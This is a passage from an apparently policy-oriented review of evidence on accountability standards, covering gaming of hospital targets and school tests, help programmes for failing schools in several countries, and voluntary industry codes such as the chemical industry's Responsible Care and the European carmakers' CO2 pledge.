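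Hospitals could also game the target for operation waiting lists. It covered only patients on the active list, so a hospital could suspend someone as unfit or unavailable for treatment, or remove them altogether. Propper and her colleagues found that when the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by 1.9% and removals by 2.7%. Some of the increase may have been proper management of out-of-date lists. The study could not follow the patients who left the lists, and some may never have received hospital treatment.

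Hospitals could also keep some patients within the waiting limit by making others wait longer. Besley and colleagues found that the number of English patients who had been waiting three to nine months rose as the first targets took effect. They interpret this as hospitals treating the longest waiters first and leaving people who would previously have had a short wait until they neared the limit. In the first two years of star ratings, the average wait was up to a month longer than it would have been without this reordering, but the effect had gone by the fourth year.

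Propper and her colleagues found no clear sign that hospitals had reordered their lists. Their result conflicts less than it appears to with that of Besley and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Besley and colleagues counted everyone still waiting, while Propper and her colleagues compared England with Scotland on whether urgent patients were admitted within 14 days and whether patients arrived with more complications. A hospital could delay routine patients by several months without affecting either of those measures. The share of urgent patients admitted quickly fell in England relative to Scotland, but the fall had begun before the policy, so Propper and her colleagues could not attribute it to the targets.

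### Altered answers and inflated scores in schools

In schools, the same pressures have led some teachers to falsify test papers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's elementary schools for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils shared improbable runs of identical answers. A teacher who filled in or changed the same block of questions on many papers would produce this pattern. They estimated that serious cheating by staff occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year. It became more common in low-achieving classrooms after 1996, when the district began to put low-scoring schools on probation and hold back pupils who failed. When the district later retested some of the suspect classes, their scores fell sharply, while classes with similar gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

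Teaching to the test breaks no rule and is more common than outright cheating. Researchers look for it by comparing scores on a test that carries consequences with scores on one that does not. Both should rise if pupils have learned more mathematics, but only the first will rise if they have practised the questions common on that test. Jacob (2005) made this comparison in Chicago and found that scores rose sharply on the district's high-stakes test, but younger pupils did no better than before on a low-stakes state test. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and gave less time to science and social studies.

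Sanctions do not always lead to score inflation. The maths gains that Dee and Jacob credited to No Child Left Behind appeared on the NAEP, a low-stakes test. In *Does school accountability pressure improve school quality?*, Hanisch-Cerda (2017) reviews the research and describes the effects of accountability as positive but modest on high-stakes tests and mixed on low-stakes ones.

Hanisch-Cerda's own research tests the question in Chile. Under a law in force since 2008, the Chilean government pays schools extra for each poor pupil and sorts them, largely by test scores, into three categories, "autonomous", "emergent" and "in recovery", which carry rewards and punishments. Earlier studies attributed gains of 0.08 to 0.2 standard deviations on the national test to the law, but they could not separate the effect of the extra money from that of the pressure. Hanisch-Cerda compared schools on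 either side of the cut-offs between categories. Crossing a cut-off affected a school's chance of being placed in a given category but did not determine it, so she used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity design.

She found no statistically significant effect on either high-stakes or low-stakes scores, in the year of classification or the year after. Parents and teachers did not respond either. Without a detectable rise in high-stakes scores, there is no gain to check against the low-stakes tests, so the Chilean result neither supports nor weakens the Chicago evidence of inflated scores. It does suggest that a formal classification with consequences can fail to create much pressure. As in North Carolina, though, a comparison at the cut-off cannot measure the effect of the system as a whole.

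### Whether low stakes keep measures honest

One argument for setting a standard without sanctions or support is that nobody has a reason to falsify a figure that carries no penalty. Evidence from Chicago supports this argument, as does evidence from English waiting lists, where suspensions and removals of patients rose with the pressure on each hospital.

But hospitals were already altering their waiting lists when the penalties were weak. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The cases ranged from junior staff following a faulty procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation. Three of the trusts had done this for about three years or more, so they must have started before the star ratings, when the targets carried no strong sanctions for managers.

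Publicity alone can lead people to game a measure. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public. Only about 2% of patients die, so one extra death can sharply raise a surgeon's death rate for the year, and the patients turned away may be those who would gain most from surgery. Tanzania's school rankings similarly led schools to enter fewer weak pupils for the exam.

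The cost-benefit model helps to explain why the absence of a formal penalty gives little protection against faking. A unit that fakes its result gains the reputational reward r and avoids the expected penalty p·f, so it benefits whenever their sum exceeds the cost of faking, regardless of how much each contributes. Suppose that v = 3, r = 4 and the expected penalty is 4, that the costs of real work are again spread evenly from 0 to 20, and that every unit fakes whenever it benefits from doing so.

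| | Faking costs 2 | Faking costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity only** | 25% do the work, 75% fake | 35% do the work, none fake |
| **Publicity and penalty** | 25% do the work, 75% fake | 45% do the work, 55% fake |

When faking is easy, publicity alone is enough to corrupt the measure, and adding a penalty produces no more real work. When faking is harder, low stakes keep the measure accurate, but a penalty would have changed the behaviour of another 10% of units. Many people in real organisations would never fake a result, so these shares are far too high. In the English studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of trusts had gamed their figures.

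Figures can also be inaccurate when the stakes are low. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Most of the errors may have come from poor records, which an organisation has little reason to improve if nobody uses them.

The table suggests making it harder to get away with faking instead of lowering the stakes. Bevan and Hood criticise the English government for leaving an "audit hole", because no one systematically checked the data behind the ratings, and they suspect that ministers preferred not to look. They recommend independent audits, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when. A second measure without consequences, such as the patient survey or NAEP, can serve the same purpose, as long as no government later attaches any to it.

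## What help for failing schools adds

A penalty gives a school a reason to improve but doesn't show its teachers how. Richard Elmore, in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Achievement* (2002), argues that anyone who demands better performance from a school owes it the capacity to deliver that performance. In return, a school that accepts an investment in its teachers' skills owes better results. By this principle, a government that sets a standard without helping schools meet it hasn't fulfilled its own obligation.

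The rival view is that failing schools mostly have the means to do better but don't try hard enough. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that staff pursue aims that differ from the public's. *School Performance, Accountability and Waiver Reforms* (Dee and Dizon-Ross, 2017) lists it as one of three reasons for chronic failure. The other two are that staff may not realise how far their school falls short of public expectations, or may realise it but fail to coordinate a response. In the cost-benefit model, Elmore's view is that failing schools face a high cost c, while the rival view is that v, r and p·f are too low to make them act.

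The best way to tell the two views apart is a trial that gives some schools help, some an incentive, some both and some neither. Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues (2019), in *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*, ran such a trial in 350 Tanzanian schools. Grants alone did not raise test scores, but there was some evidence that teacher bonuses alone did. Schools that received both improved by more than the two separate effects combined, so many of them probably lacked both the means and the motivation to improve.

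Most of the other evidence is harder to interpret because it comes from programmes that offered help but had no comparable group under pressure. If the help failed, the staff may not have been trying, or the government may have sent the wrong kind of help. If it worked by paying for extra people, they may have done the work while the existing staff carried on as before. Help that works only when teachers change their own teaching is a better test of Elmore's view.

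### Money for people in South Korea

South Korea's School for Improvement programme began in March 2010. The government tests all ninth-graders in five subjects and counts those who lack a basic understanding of a subject as underperforming. A middle school had to join the programme if its underperforming share, averaged over the subjects, was at least 20% in 2009. Woo, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Carrot and Stick?*, describe what it then received:

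- The school got about $70,000 a year, which it could spend only on staffing: teachers' aides, extra classes after school, or consultants.
- The consultants were a team from the education ministry, who identified pupils at risk, evaluated lessons, watched how the staff worked together and proposed remedies.

Schools faced no explicit penalty if they failed to improve, but the government published every school's results on its website.

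Woo and colleagues compared schools on either side of the 20% line, using a fuzzy regression discontinuity design because some schools below it joined voluntarily. In the 2010 test, eligibility for the programme cut the share of underperforming pupils by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18% of the share at the line. Results improved in all five subjects. Average scores rose too, so schools don't seem to have neglected their stronger pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall from 20% to 16.3% corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.14 standard deviations for every pupil.

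The government published results on both sides of the line, so publication alone cannot explain the difference. The label of failure might, since schools in the programme had officially failed. But Woo and colleagues found larger effects where the money came to more per pupil, which suggests that the resources mattered more than the shame. The study's main weakness is that it covers only the programme's first year and only 104 schools above the line. The estimate also ranges from 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the adjustments and which schools are included.

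Simply comparing the 104 schools with all others would have made the programme look far more effective. The underperforming share fell from 24.7% to 9.1% in one year in the 104 schools and from 6.9% to 5.4% in the others. That gives an apparent effect of 14.1 percentage points, almost four times the estimate at the line. The programme may have helped the weakest schools most, but much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from schools that had an unusually bad year in 2009 and would have recovered anyway.

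### Materials, then teaching, in Chile

Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003) show in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores* how much such recoveries can mislead. They studied P-900, a Chilean programme that from 1990 helped about 900 schools whose fourth-grade scores were low in 1988. Comparing these schools' gains with those of other schools suggests that the programme raised scores by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. But when they pretended that a similar programme had started after the 1984 tests, and "treated" the lowest-scoring fifth of schools on paper, they found almost the same maths gain by 1988, even though no programme existed in those years.

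Their regression discontinuity estimates are smaller, with no effect on scores by 1990 and an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations of schools' gains by 1992. In its first two years the programme concentrated on repairing buildings and supplying textbooks, classroom libraries, cassette recorders and copying machines. In 1992 it added weekly workshops where ministry supervisors trained teachers to teach language and maths, and twice-weekly after-school tutoring for groups of 15 to 20 third- and fourth-graders who had fallen behind.

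The timing suggests, but does not prove, that teaching support works and equipment doesn't. Pupils tested in 1990 had spent one year in the programme, while those tested in 1992 could have spent three, so the books may have needed more time to work. The workshops and tutoring also began together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Officials openly called the programme "intensive care for schools", and Chay and colleagues add that they cannot separate the effects of the help from those of extra effort by schools that felt threatened.

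### Plans and money in Brazil, ratings and plans in India

Brazil's PDE-Escola programme put more emphasis on planning. Between 2007 and 2012 it paid about 37,000 schools, nearly all of which had scored at or below set cut-offs on the Ideb index. To get the money, the head and representatives of the teachers studied a manual, assessed their school with three instruments and wrote a strategic plan. A committee in the local or state education department reviewed the plan, and then the ministry reviewed it before releasing the funds. Schools were supposed to spend the money mainly on services and materials to improve management and results. Under the 2011 rules, they could spend no more than 15% of the money for running costs on staff training.

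Araújo, Sobreira and colleagues, in *Gestão Escolar e Desempenho Educacional*, compared pupils in schools on either side of the cut-offs. The two groups were most alike among fifth-graders in the schools the ministry chose on their 2005 index. After adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and school facilities, the study found no significant effect in any test from 2009 to 2015. The 2009 estimate rules out a gain in Portuguese of more than about 3 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 50. The estimates for 2011 and 2013 are less precise, and the true effect on Portuguese in 2013 could have been as large as 7 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, about the size of the Korean gain.

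*Gestão Escolar e Desempenho Educacional* (Araújo, 2022), an earlier dissertation on the same programme, described the programme's effects as generally negative. The article also reports many negative estimates, but they are weak evidence that the programme did harm, because they come mostly from ninth-graders, among whom the two groups differed from the start, or from unadjusted comparisons. The adjusted comparison is also limited, because for the 2009 tests it covers only about a quarter as many fifth-graders as the unadjusted one.

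Araújo and colleagues suggest that the programme failed because schools lost nothing by ignoring their plans. A school that did so still received its second instalment. They contrast this with a pilot in São Paulo that combined management help with targets, monitoring and bonuses, and raised maths scores by 5 to 8 points. But results in Korean schools improved with neither bonuses nor penalties. The lack of incentives may have weakened PDE-Escola, but it can't be the whole explanation. The spending also differed. The Korean money paid for people who worked with pupils and teachers, while much of the Brazilian money went on other things. Some of the Brazilian plans may also have been poor, despite the two rounds of approval.

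An evaluation of the programme before 2007, when it covered only some regions, found that participating schools had improved their management practices and teaching materials, as the planners had asked, but that their pupils' results were no better.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh produced much the same result. Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, studied a programme that assessed 1,774 randomly chosen schools, gave each one a detailed rating and had it draw up its own improvement plan. The programme did not change anyone's incentives. Nearly all the schools completed the assessment, and the ratings reflected real differences between schools. But teachers taught as before, and pupils learned no more than in other schools. Local officials told the researchers that the main change was more reporting and paperwork.

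Officials nevertheless regarded the programme as a success because the records they could see showed completed forms, and the Indian government extended the approach to more than 600,000 schools. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, except that here the government supplied the formal structure that schools could adopt without changing their lessons.

The trial seems to count against the idea that schools fail because they don't know their weaknesses, since schools learned theirs from the ratings and that wasn't enough. It doesn't show whether they lacked effort or capacity, because a plan provides neither.

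### Kentucky and Louisiana

The evidence for planning was more hopeful under the American waivers from No Child Left Behind, which brought states no extra money. Michigan's "Focus" label, for schools with wide achievement gaps, had little lasting effect, but Focus schools in Kentucky and Louisiana responded very differently from each other.

| | Kentucky | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Main route onto the list | Scores of disadvantaged pupils in the lowest tenth | An F for the school's overall results |
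| Public label | Focus school | Focus school and F grade |
| Planning | Detailed plan with prescribed contents, posted online | Needs assessment with loosely defined remedies |
| Help from the state | An office that mainly served the state's very weakest schools | Advisory teams open to all schools |
| Federal monitors' verdict in August 2013 | "Not Meeting Expectations" | "Not Meeting Expectations" |
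| Effect on results | Gains in maths and reading | None detected over three years |

Every Kentucky school had to write an improvement plan. A committee that included parents, pupils and local people assessed the school's needs from data, chose priorities, and gave each task a responsible person, a timetable and a source of funds. Focus schools' plans also had to explain how the school would close the gaps between groups of pupils, match lessons to the new academic standards, and give teachers time to study results together and training that fitted the plan. The state notified focus schools in late October 2012, and they had 90 days to write their plans.

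*The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers* (Bonilla and Dee, 2017) compared schools on either side of the cut-off. In 2013–14, the first full year, the share of disadvantaged pupils proficient in maths was about 5 percentage points higher in Focus schools, from a base of roughly 30%. In reading it was about 3.5 points higher, from a base of 37%. Bonilla and Dee report these as relative gains of 17% and 9%. If scores follow a bell curve, the gains equal about 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations, which makes the maths gain about as large as the Korean one.

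The estimated effects on the shares of pupils reaching the levels above and below "proficient" were also positive, and most were statistically significant. Coaching only the pupils just below the pass mark would not have changed these shares. Pupils outside the disadvantaged group did at least as well as before. However, the scores come from the same state test that decided whether a school left the list, and the study has no low-stakes test to check them against.

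Dee and Dizon-Ross compared Louisiana schools just below the cut-off for an F grade with schools just above it. Those below did no better on the state's overall school score in any of the next three years, or in any of four subjects in the first two years. The study covers only 94 Focus schools, so it could have missed a small improvement. For the first year, it can rule out an effect larger than about 0.2 standard deviations of school scores, which would be much smaller in standard deviations of individual pupils' scores.

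### Why the two states differed

Bonilla and Dee offer several explanations for Kentucky's success, and the comparison with Louisiana helps to test them.

Kentucky pooled its disadvantaged pupils into a single large group, which may have helped by encouraging schools to reform as a whole instead of concentrating on a few pupils. But this does not explain the difference between the states, because Louisiana graded schools on their overall results and so also gave them no reason to concentrate on one group.

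Kentucky also had a reputation as an energetic reformer, and Bonilla and Dee suspect that it carried out its policy more faithfully. But the state's recorded support for Focus schools is less impressive. Its support office dealt with them mostly by reviewing their plans and kept no record of other contacts, and only one Focus school underwent a full management audit. Federal monitors gave both states the same poor verdict in the same month. Kentucky later satisfied them, while Louisiana got its extension with a warning to improve its support. If Kentucky did support these schools better, its school districts probably deserve the credit. The Lexington-area district, for example, gave each principal a mentor, usually a retired principal.

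Pressure doesn't easily explain the different results in Kentucky and Louisiana, because Louisiana applied more of it. Kentucky schools did face some pressure. A school that stayed on the list for several years could move to a harsher category, and one high school celebrated leaving the list with a carnival. But an F is easier to understand than "Focus school", and newspapers covered Louisiana's grades every year. Dee and Dizon-Ross expected the grades to strengthen the effect, as low grades had led to improvement in Florida and New York City. They think Louisiana's grades may have failed because people did not trust them. The state raised the cut-off for an F from 65 to 75 points in a year, and later adjusted the grades so that their distribution stayed the same. Changes like these make it hard for a school to tell what score it will need next year, so it has less reason to aim for one.

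The remaining explanation is the planning and the accompanying teacher training. In a 2015 survey, teachers in Kentucky's Focus schools rated their training more highly than teachers in similar schools did. They were more likely to report that it included follow-up, chances to work with colleagues, and methods that met their pupils' needs. They were not significantly more likely to have had training on achievement gaps or the new standards, so the training seems to have differed in quality rather than subject.

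This is the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The survey took place a year after the test results it is supposed to explain. Bonilla and Dee read the plans from the two largest districts and found that nearly all schools had followed the state's advice, whether or not they were Focus schools. They could not tell whether Focus schools carried out their plans any differently. Schools in Brazil and Madhya Pradesh also wrote detailed plans, without better results, so planning is not enough. In Kentucky, planning may have worked because it led to better training.

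It is also unclear whether the gains lasted. In 2014–15 Kentucky extended the extra planning requirements to nearly all the schools in the comparison. The estimated effects then shrank and became statistically insignificant in Bonilla and Dee's preferred sample, but remained significant in a wider one. If planning had caused the gains, the gap should have narrowed once the other schools had to plan too. But it would also have narrowed if the effect had worn off, as Bonilla and Dee acknowledge.

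### Which kinds of help have evidence behind them

Set side by side, the programmes suggest that the kind of help matters more than whether a school gets any.

| Kind of help | Where | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Grants with no incentive | Tanzania | None |
| Buildings and materials | Chile, to 1990 | None detected |
| Management plans and money | Brazil | No significant effect |
| Ratings and plans | Madhya Pradesh | None |
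| General advice open to all schools | Louisiana | None detected |
| Aides, extra classes and consultants | South Korea | 18% fewer underperforming pupils |
| Workshops and tutoring added to materials | Chile, by 1992 | About 0.2 standard deviations |
| Detailed plans with better teacher training | Kentucky | Higher proficiency in maths and reading |

In all three successful programmes, somebody worked directly with pupils or helped teachers with their teaching. Money helped in South Korea, where schools could spend it only on people who did this work. This pattern comes from only a few programmes in very different countries, and none of the three studies compared one kind of help with another. However, in North Carolina, tutoring under No Child Left Behind had no clear effect on the average results of schools that had to offer it.

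American experience with "comprehensive school reform" supports the same distinction between general plans and specific teaching. From 1998 to 2005 the federal government spent $1.8 billion on grants for weak schools that agreed to overhaul themselves using eleven broad strategies, including measurable goals, staff training and outside assistance. According to Bonilla and Dee's review of the research, evaluations found little evidence that the programme raised achievement. A 2003 review of many studies found better results for three models, Direct Instruction, Success for All and the School Development Program, especially in schools that used them for several years. The first two give teachers a detailed teaching method. The third relies on school-wide planning and community involvement, so planning may also work when it follows a tested model.

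South Korea's experience is relevant to the dispute between Elmore and his critics because it shows that extra resources can raise results without a threat, although the aides may have done the work themselves. Chile's workshops and Kentucky's training are closer to what Elmore had in mind, because they depended on teachers using what they had learned. But both programs also labelled schools publicly, so neither shows that capacity was all these schools lacked. Tanzania's school rankings raised exam results with no extra resources, which suggests that some schools there could do more with what they had. A government that doesn't know which problem a school has would be sensible to combine expert teaching support with some pressure to use it.

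### Whether help rewards failure

Giving schools money for low scores gives them a reason to do badly. Chay and colleagues raise the possibility that school staff in Chile reduced their effort in the hope of joining the programme. In Wales, hospital managers believed that failure would bring extra funds.

In the cost-benefit model, this is a serious problem when help benefits staff without reducing the cost of improving. Suppose, as before, that a standard and publicity lead 35% of schools to act. Help that reduces the cost of improving by 4 raises the share to 55%. If missing the standard also brings staff a benefit worth 1, the share is 50%, which is still 15 points higher than without help. But if the money buys things worth 2 to the staff and does not reduce the cost of improving, the share falls to 25%. The danger is greatest with money that schools can spend as they like, which also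 has the weakest record of raising scores. It is smaller with help such as inspectors observing lessons, which few head teachers would accept public failure to get.

Direct evidence of schools failing on purpose is scarce. Araújo and colleagues found no cluster of schools just below the cut-offs for PDE-Escola, and Woo and colleagues found none at the Korean cut-off. But these checks provide limited evidence. Korean schools took the 2009 test before the programme existed, so they had no reason to fail it. In Brazil's later rounds, a school might have guessed that a low score would bring money, but it could not aim for the cut-off because the ministry had not yet set it. Schools that had merely stopped trying would not cluster at the cut-off either.

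Chance also weakens the link between effort and help. Chay and colleagues ranked Chilean schools by their scores in four different years and counted how often each one fell in the lowest fifth. The pattern was closer to a random draw than to the same schools landing there every time, especially among small schools. A government that selects schools on one year's scores will therefore send much of its help to schools that were unlucky, and in Chile some of it went to schools with fairly well-off pupils. Averaging several years' scores would target the help better, and a school would have to do badly for years to qualify.

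Governments can also limit the reward for failing. PDE-Escola paid each school only once, so a school could not keep getting money by failing repeatedly. The Brazilian state of Ceará gives its prize money to schools with high scores. A winning school gets 75% of its prize at once. To get the rest, it must keep up its own results and support a school that scored badly, and part of the payment depends on the weaker school reaching its targets. Araújo and colleagues cite an evaluation that found consistent effects only when the support was for second-graders, who are learning to read, but those effects were still detectable a decade later.

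## Voluntary standards in industry

Ministries impose targets on schools and hospitals, but firms can usually choose whether to join a voluntary programme, as AI companies choose whether to make safety pledges. Firms that join may therefore differ from those that don't before the programme begins, so comparing the two groups can be misleading even if the data are accurate.

Suppose a voluntary programme to cut pollution has no effect. An industry has 40 old plants, which cut their pollution by 2% a year, and 60 new ones, which cut theirs by 6%. If 30 old plants and 10 new ones join, members cut pollution by an average of 3% a year and non-members by 5.3%. The programme would seem to have slowed its members down, but if mostly new plants had joined, it would have seemed to work.

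Weak performers have a particular reason to join because membership gives them cover from criticism. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe membership as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted industry practice. Critics also find it harder to tell a dirty firm from a clean one when both have signed the same code. This protection lasts only while outsiders cannot measure what each firm does.

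### One firm's accident, every firm's reputation

The chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in response to a disaster at a single company. In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

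Managers concluded that a company with an excellent safety record would still suffer if a competitor had an accident. Barnett and King tested this belief with share prices in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They measured how the shares of other firms with chemical operations moved in the days after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed someone. Accidents lowered other firms' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, and this effect shrank after Responsible Care began.

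Firms that share a reputation have a reason to act together, but also a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose cleaning up a plant costs 5 and improves the industry's reputation by 30 in total, and each firm benefits in proportion to its size. A firm with 1% of the industry gains 0.3 and won't do it, while a firm with 20% gains 6 and will, even if nobody else does. Large firms may therefore start a programme and take it seriously while many smaller members do little.

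### What Responsible Care required

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours.

Responsible Care was not strictly a performance standard, because its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying how much. Each firm set its own target. King and Lenox note that a firm could satisfy the code by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. The programme was closer to what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, although it had no regulator.

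Each year firms assessed their own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. The association did not require an outside check. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled none.

Informal pressure was supposed to make up for the missing penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could identify the laggards, embarrass them and show them what worked. This made the industry a good test of whether peer pressure, shared norms and technical advice can replace sanctions.

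### Whether members polluted less

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

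The firms that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than non-members. They also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than expected for their size and branch. This fits the idea that weak performers join to shield themselves from criticism, although King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully.

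From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, after adjustment for size, branch, visibility and initial emissions. The difference was about a ninth of a standard deviation of firms' yearly improvement. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time to account for lasting differences between firms that they could not measure. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. It relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so this method had little chance of detecting an effect.

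A before-and-after comparison from the same study is more informative. Before 1990, firms in the association cut their emissions at about the same rate as other firms. From 1990, non-members' yearly reduction was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was only about 2 points larger. This difference remains significant when each firm is compared with itself over time. However, the data cover only three years before the programme, too few to establish that the two groups' emissions were following parallel trends.

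King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have made campaigners and regulators pay more attention to non-members. If so, non-members improved faster partly because of the programme, and comparing members with them makes members look worse than a comparison with unaffected firms would. Members would still have gained protection without doing more to earn it.

Economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with selection more directly. They needed an *instrument*, something that made a firm more likely to join but did not itself affect pollution at the plant they were studying. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. Pressure from neighbours or regulators at a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too.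 But that pressure should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits.

This works only if lessons from one plant don't spread to the others. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, the instrument would be invalid. For firms with a single plant, the study used other instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Firms that join trade associations may differ from those that don't in ways that affect pollution, so this instrument is also doubtful. The study's statistical tests did not reject the instruments, but such tests cannot prove them valid.

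In the early version, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee before the correction for selection and only 3% to 5% more after it, so most of the difference came from the kind of firm that joined. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so such an increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

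The change from a few per cent to 15.9% between versions shows how much the result depends on the sample and method. The claim that Responsible Care made pollution worse is therefore less secure than the precise figure suggests. But neither team found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average, even though they handled selection differently. King and Lenox point out that the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years they studied, so a trade association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the programme as a success.

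### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents, the problem that led to its creation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The first estimate implies a rate of about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, so the second would be a reduction of roughly 15%.

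The larger estimate uses pollution-related regulatory pressure on a firm as its instrument. That pressure might also lead a firm to replace old equipment, which would prevent accidents whether or not the firm joined. The matching estimate cannot account for differences that the researchers did not observe. Together, the estimates support the conclusion that joining reduces accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

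One reason for the contrast with pollution may be that a firm bears much of the cost of its own accidents. Barnett and King found that an accident of average severity reduced the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4% within five days, and that a worker's death reduced it by a further 2.6%. A firm that learned from other members how to prevent explosions would benefit directly. Routine emissions harm mainly other people, and outsiders notice them less. In the cost-benefit model, the programme could reduce the cost c of safety by spreading advice, which firms already had a reason to use.

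Interviews at 16 medium-sized members in 1995 fit this explanation. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that some managers called Responsible Care a new way of thinking, while others said it had made little difference beyond paperwork. But nearly all the firms had done more to involve staff in relations with neighbours, and all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals. A study of emissions would miss these changes in behaviour.

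The industry's reputation also benefited. Barnett and King found that an accident at a member firm did less harm to other firms' share prices once Responsible Care existed. Investors may have thought members had become safer, a view the accident studies partly support, or the association's advertising and plant tours may have reassured them. Fading memories of Bhopal may also have contributed. If reassurance explains the result, the programme achieved one of its aims without the firms having to pollute less.

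### The industry's reply, and outside auditors

The association began tightening the programme before the critical studies appeared. In 1994 it offered members voluntary reviews by teams of industry managers and outsiders. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice into effect, and it started reporting lagging firms to a committee of its board. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and show them the list. Only about half of members had undergone an outside review by then.

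Terry Yosie, the association's vice-president for Responsible Care, answered Lenox in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the association was taking the criticism seriously, had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, and had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. He did not dispute the findings in detail. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that, after some initial resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline firms that did not comply.

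From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor, as many critics had asked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

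These results suggest that adding outside auditors was not enough to make the standards work, though they don't prove that certification achieved nothing. The most likely reason is that the audits did not measure results. The earlier reviews required a firm to show that it had a plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. Certification after 2005 also applied to management systems and set no limit on emissions, so a firm could pass every audit without reducing its pollution.

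King is more optimistic. He cites evidence that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) claims a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The figure covers only members, so it can't show whether they did better than other firms.

The chemical distributors' association did expel firms, ending three memberships in 1995 and nine more later when firms refused an inspection. Nash attributes this difference from Responsible Care to pressure from customers and suppliers. The distributors bought from large manufacturers that wanted proof of safe handling and could switch to other distributors. Manufacturers in Responsible Care that fell behind usually faced no such pressure. Nobody has shown that the distributors' stricter rules reduced accidents or pollution,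 but their history suggests that an association can enforce a code when its members' trading partners value membership.

### The European carmakers' CO2 target

A government that threatens to regulate can put similar pressure on a whole industry. American nuclear operators police one another through an institute they founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That threat was specific to each plant and fairly quick, whereas European carmakers faced a slower and vaguer one.

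In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre by 2008. CORDIS's *Agreement on CO2 emissions from cars* describes this as a cut of about 25%. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised the same for 2009. Unlike Responsible Care, the agreement set a measured level, so it was a performance standard. It carried no fine, but carmakers knew that the Commission might propose a law if they failed.

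Carmakers failed to keep their voluntary promise on emissions. The European Commission (2010) concluded in its review that the objectives had been "only partly achieved". The European Environment Agency's figures for all new cars sold in the EU show how emissions changed under the promise and then under the law.

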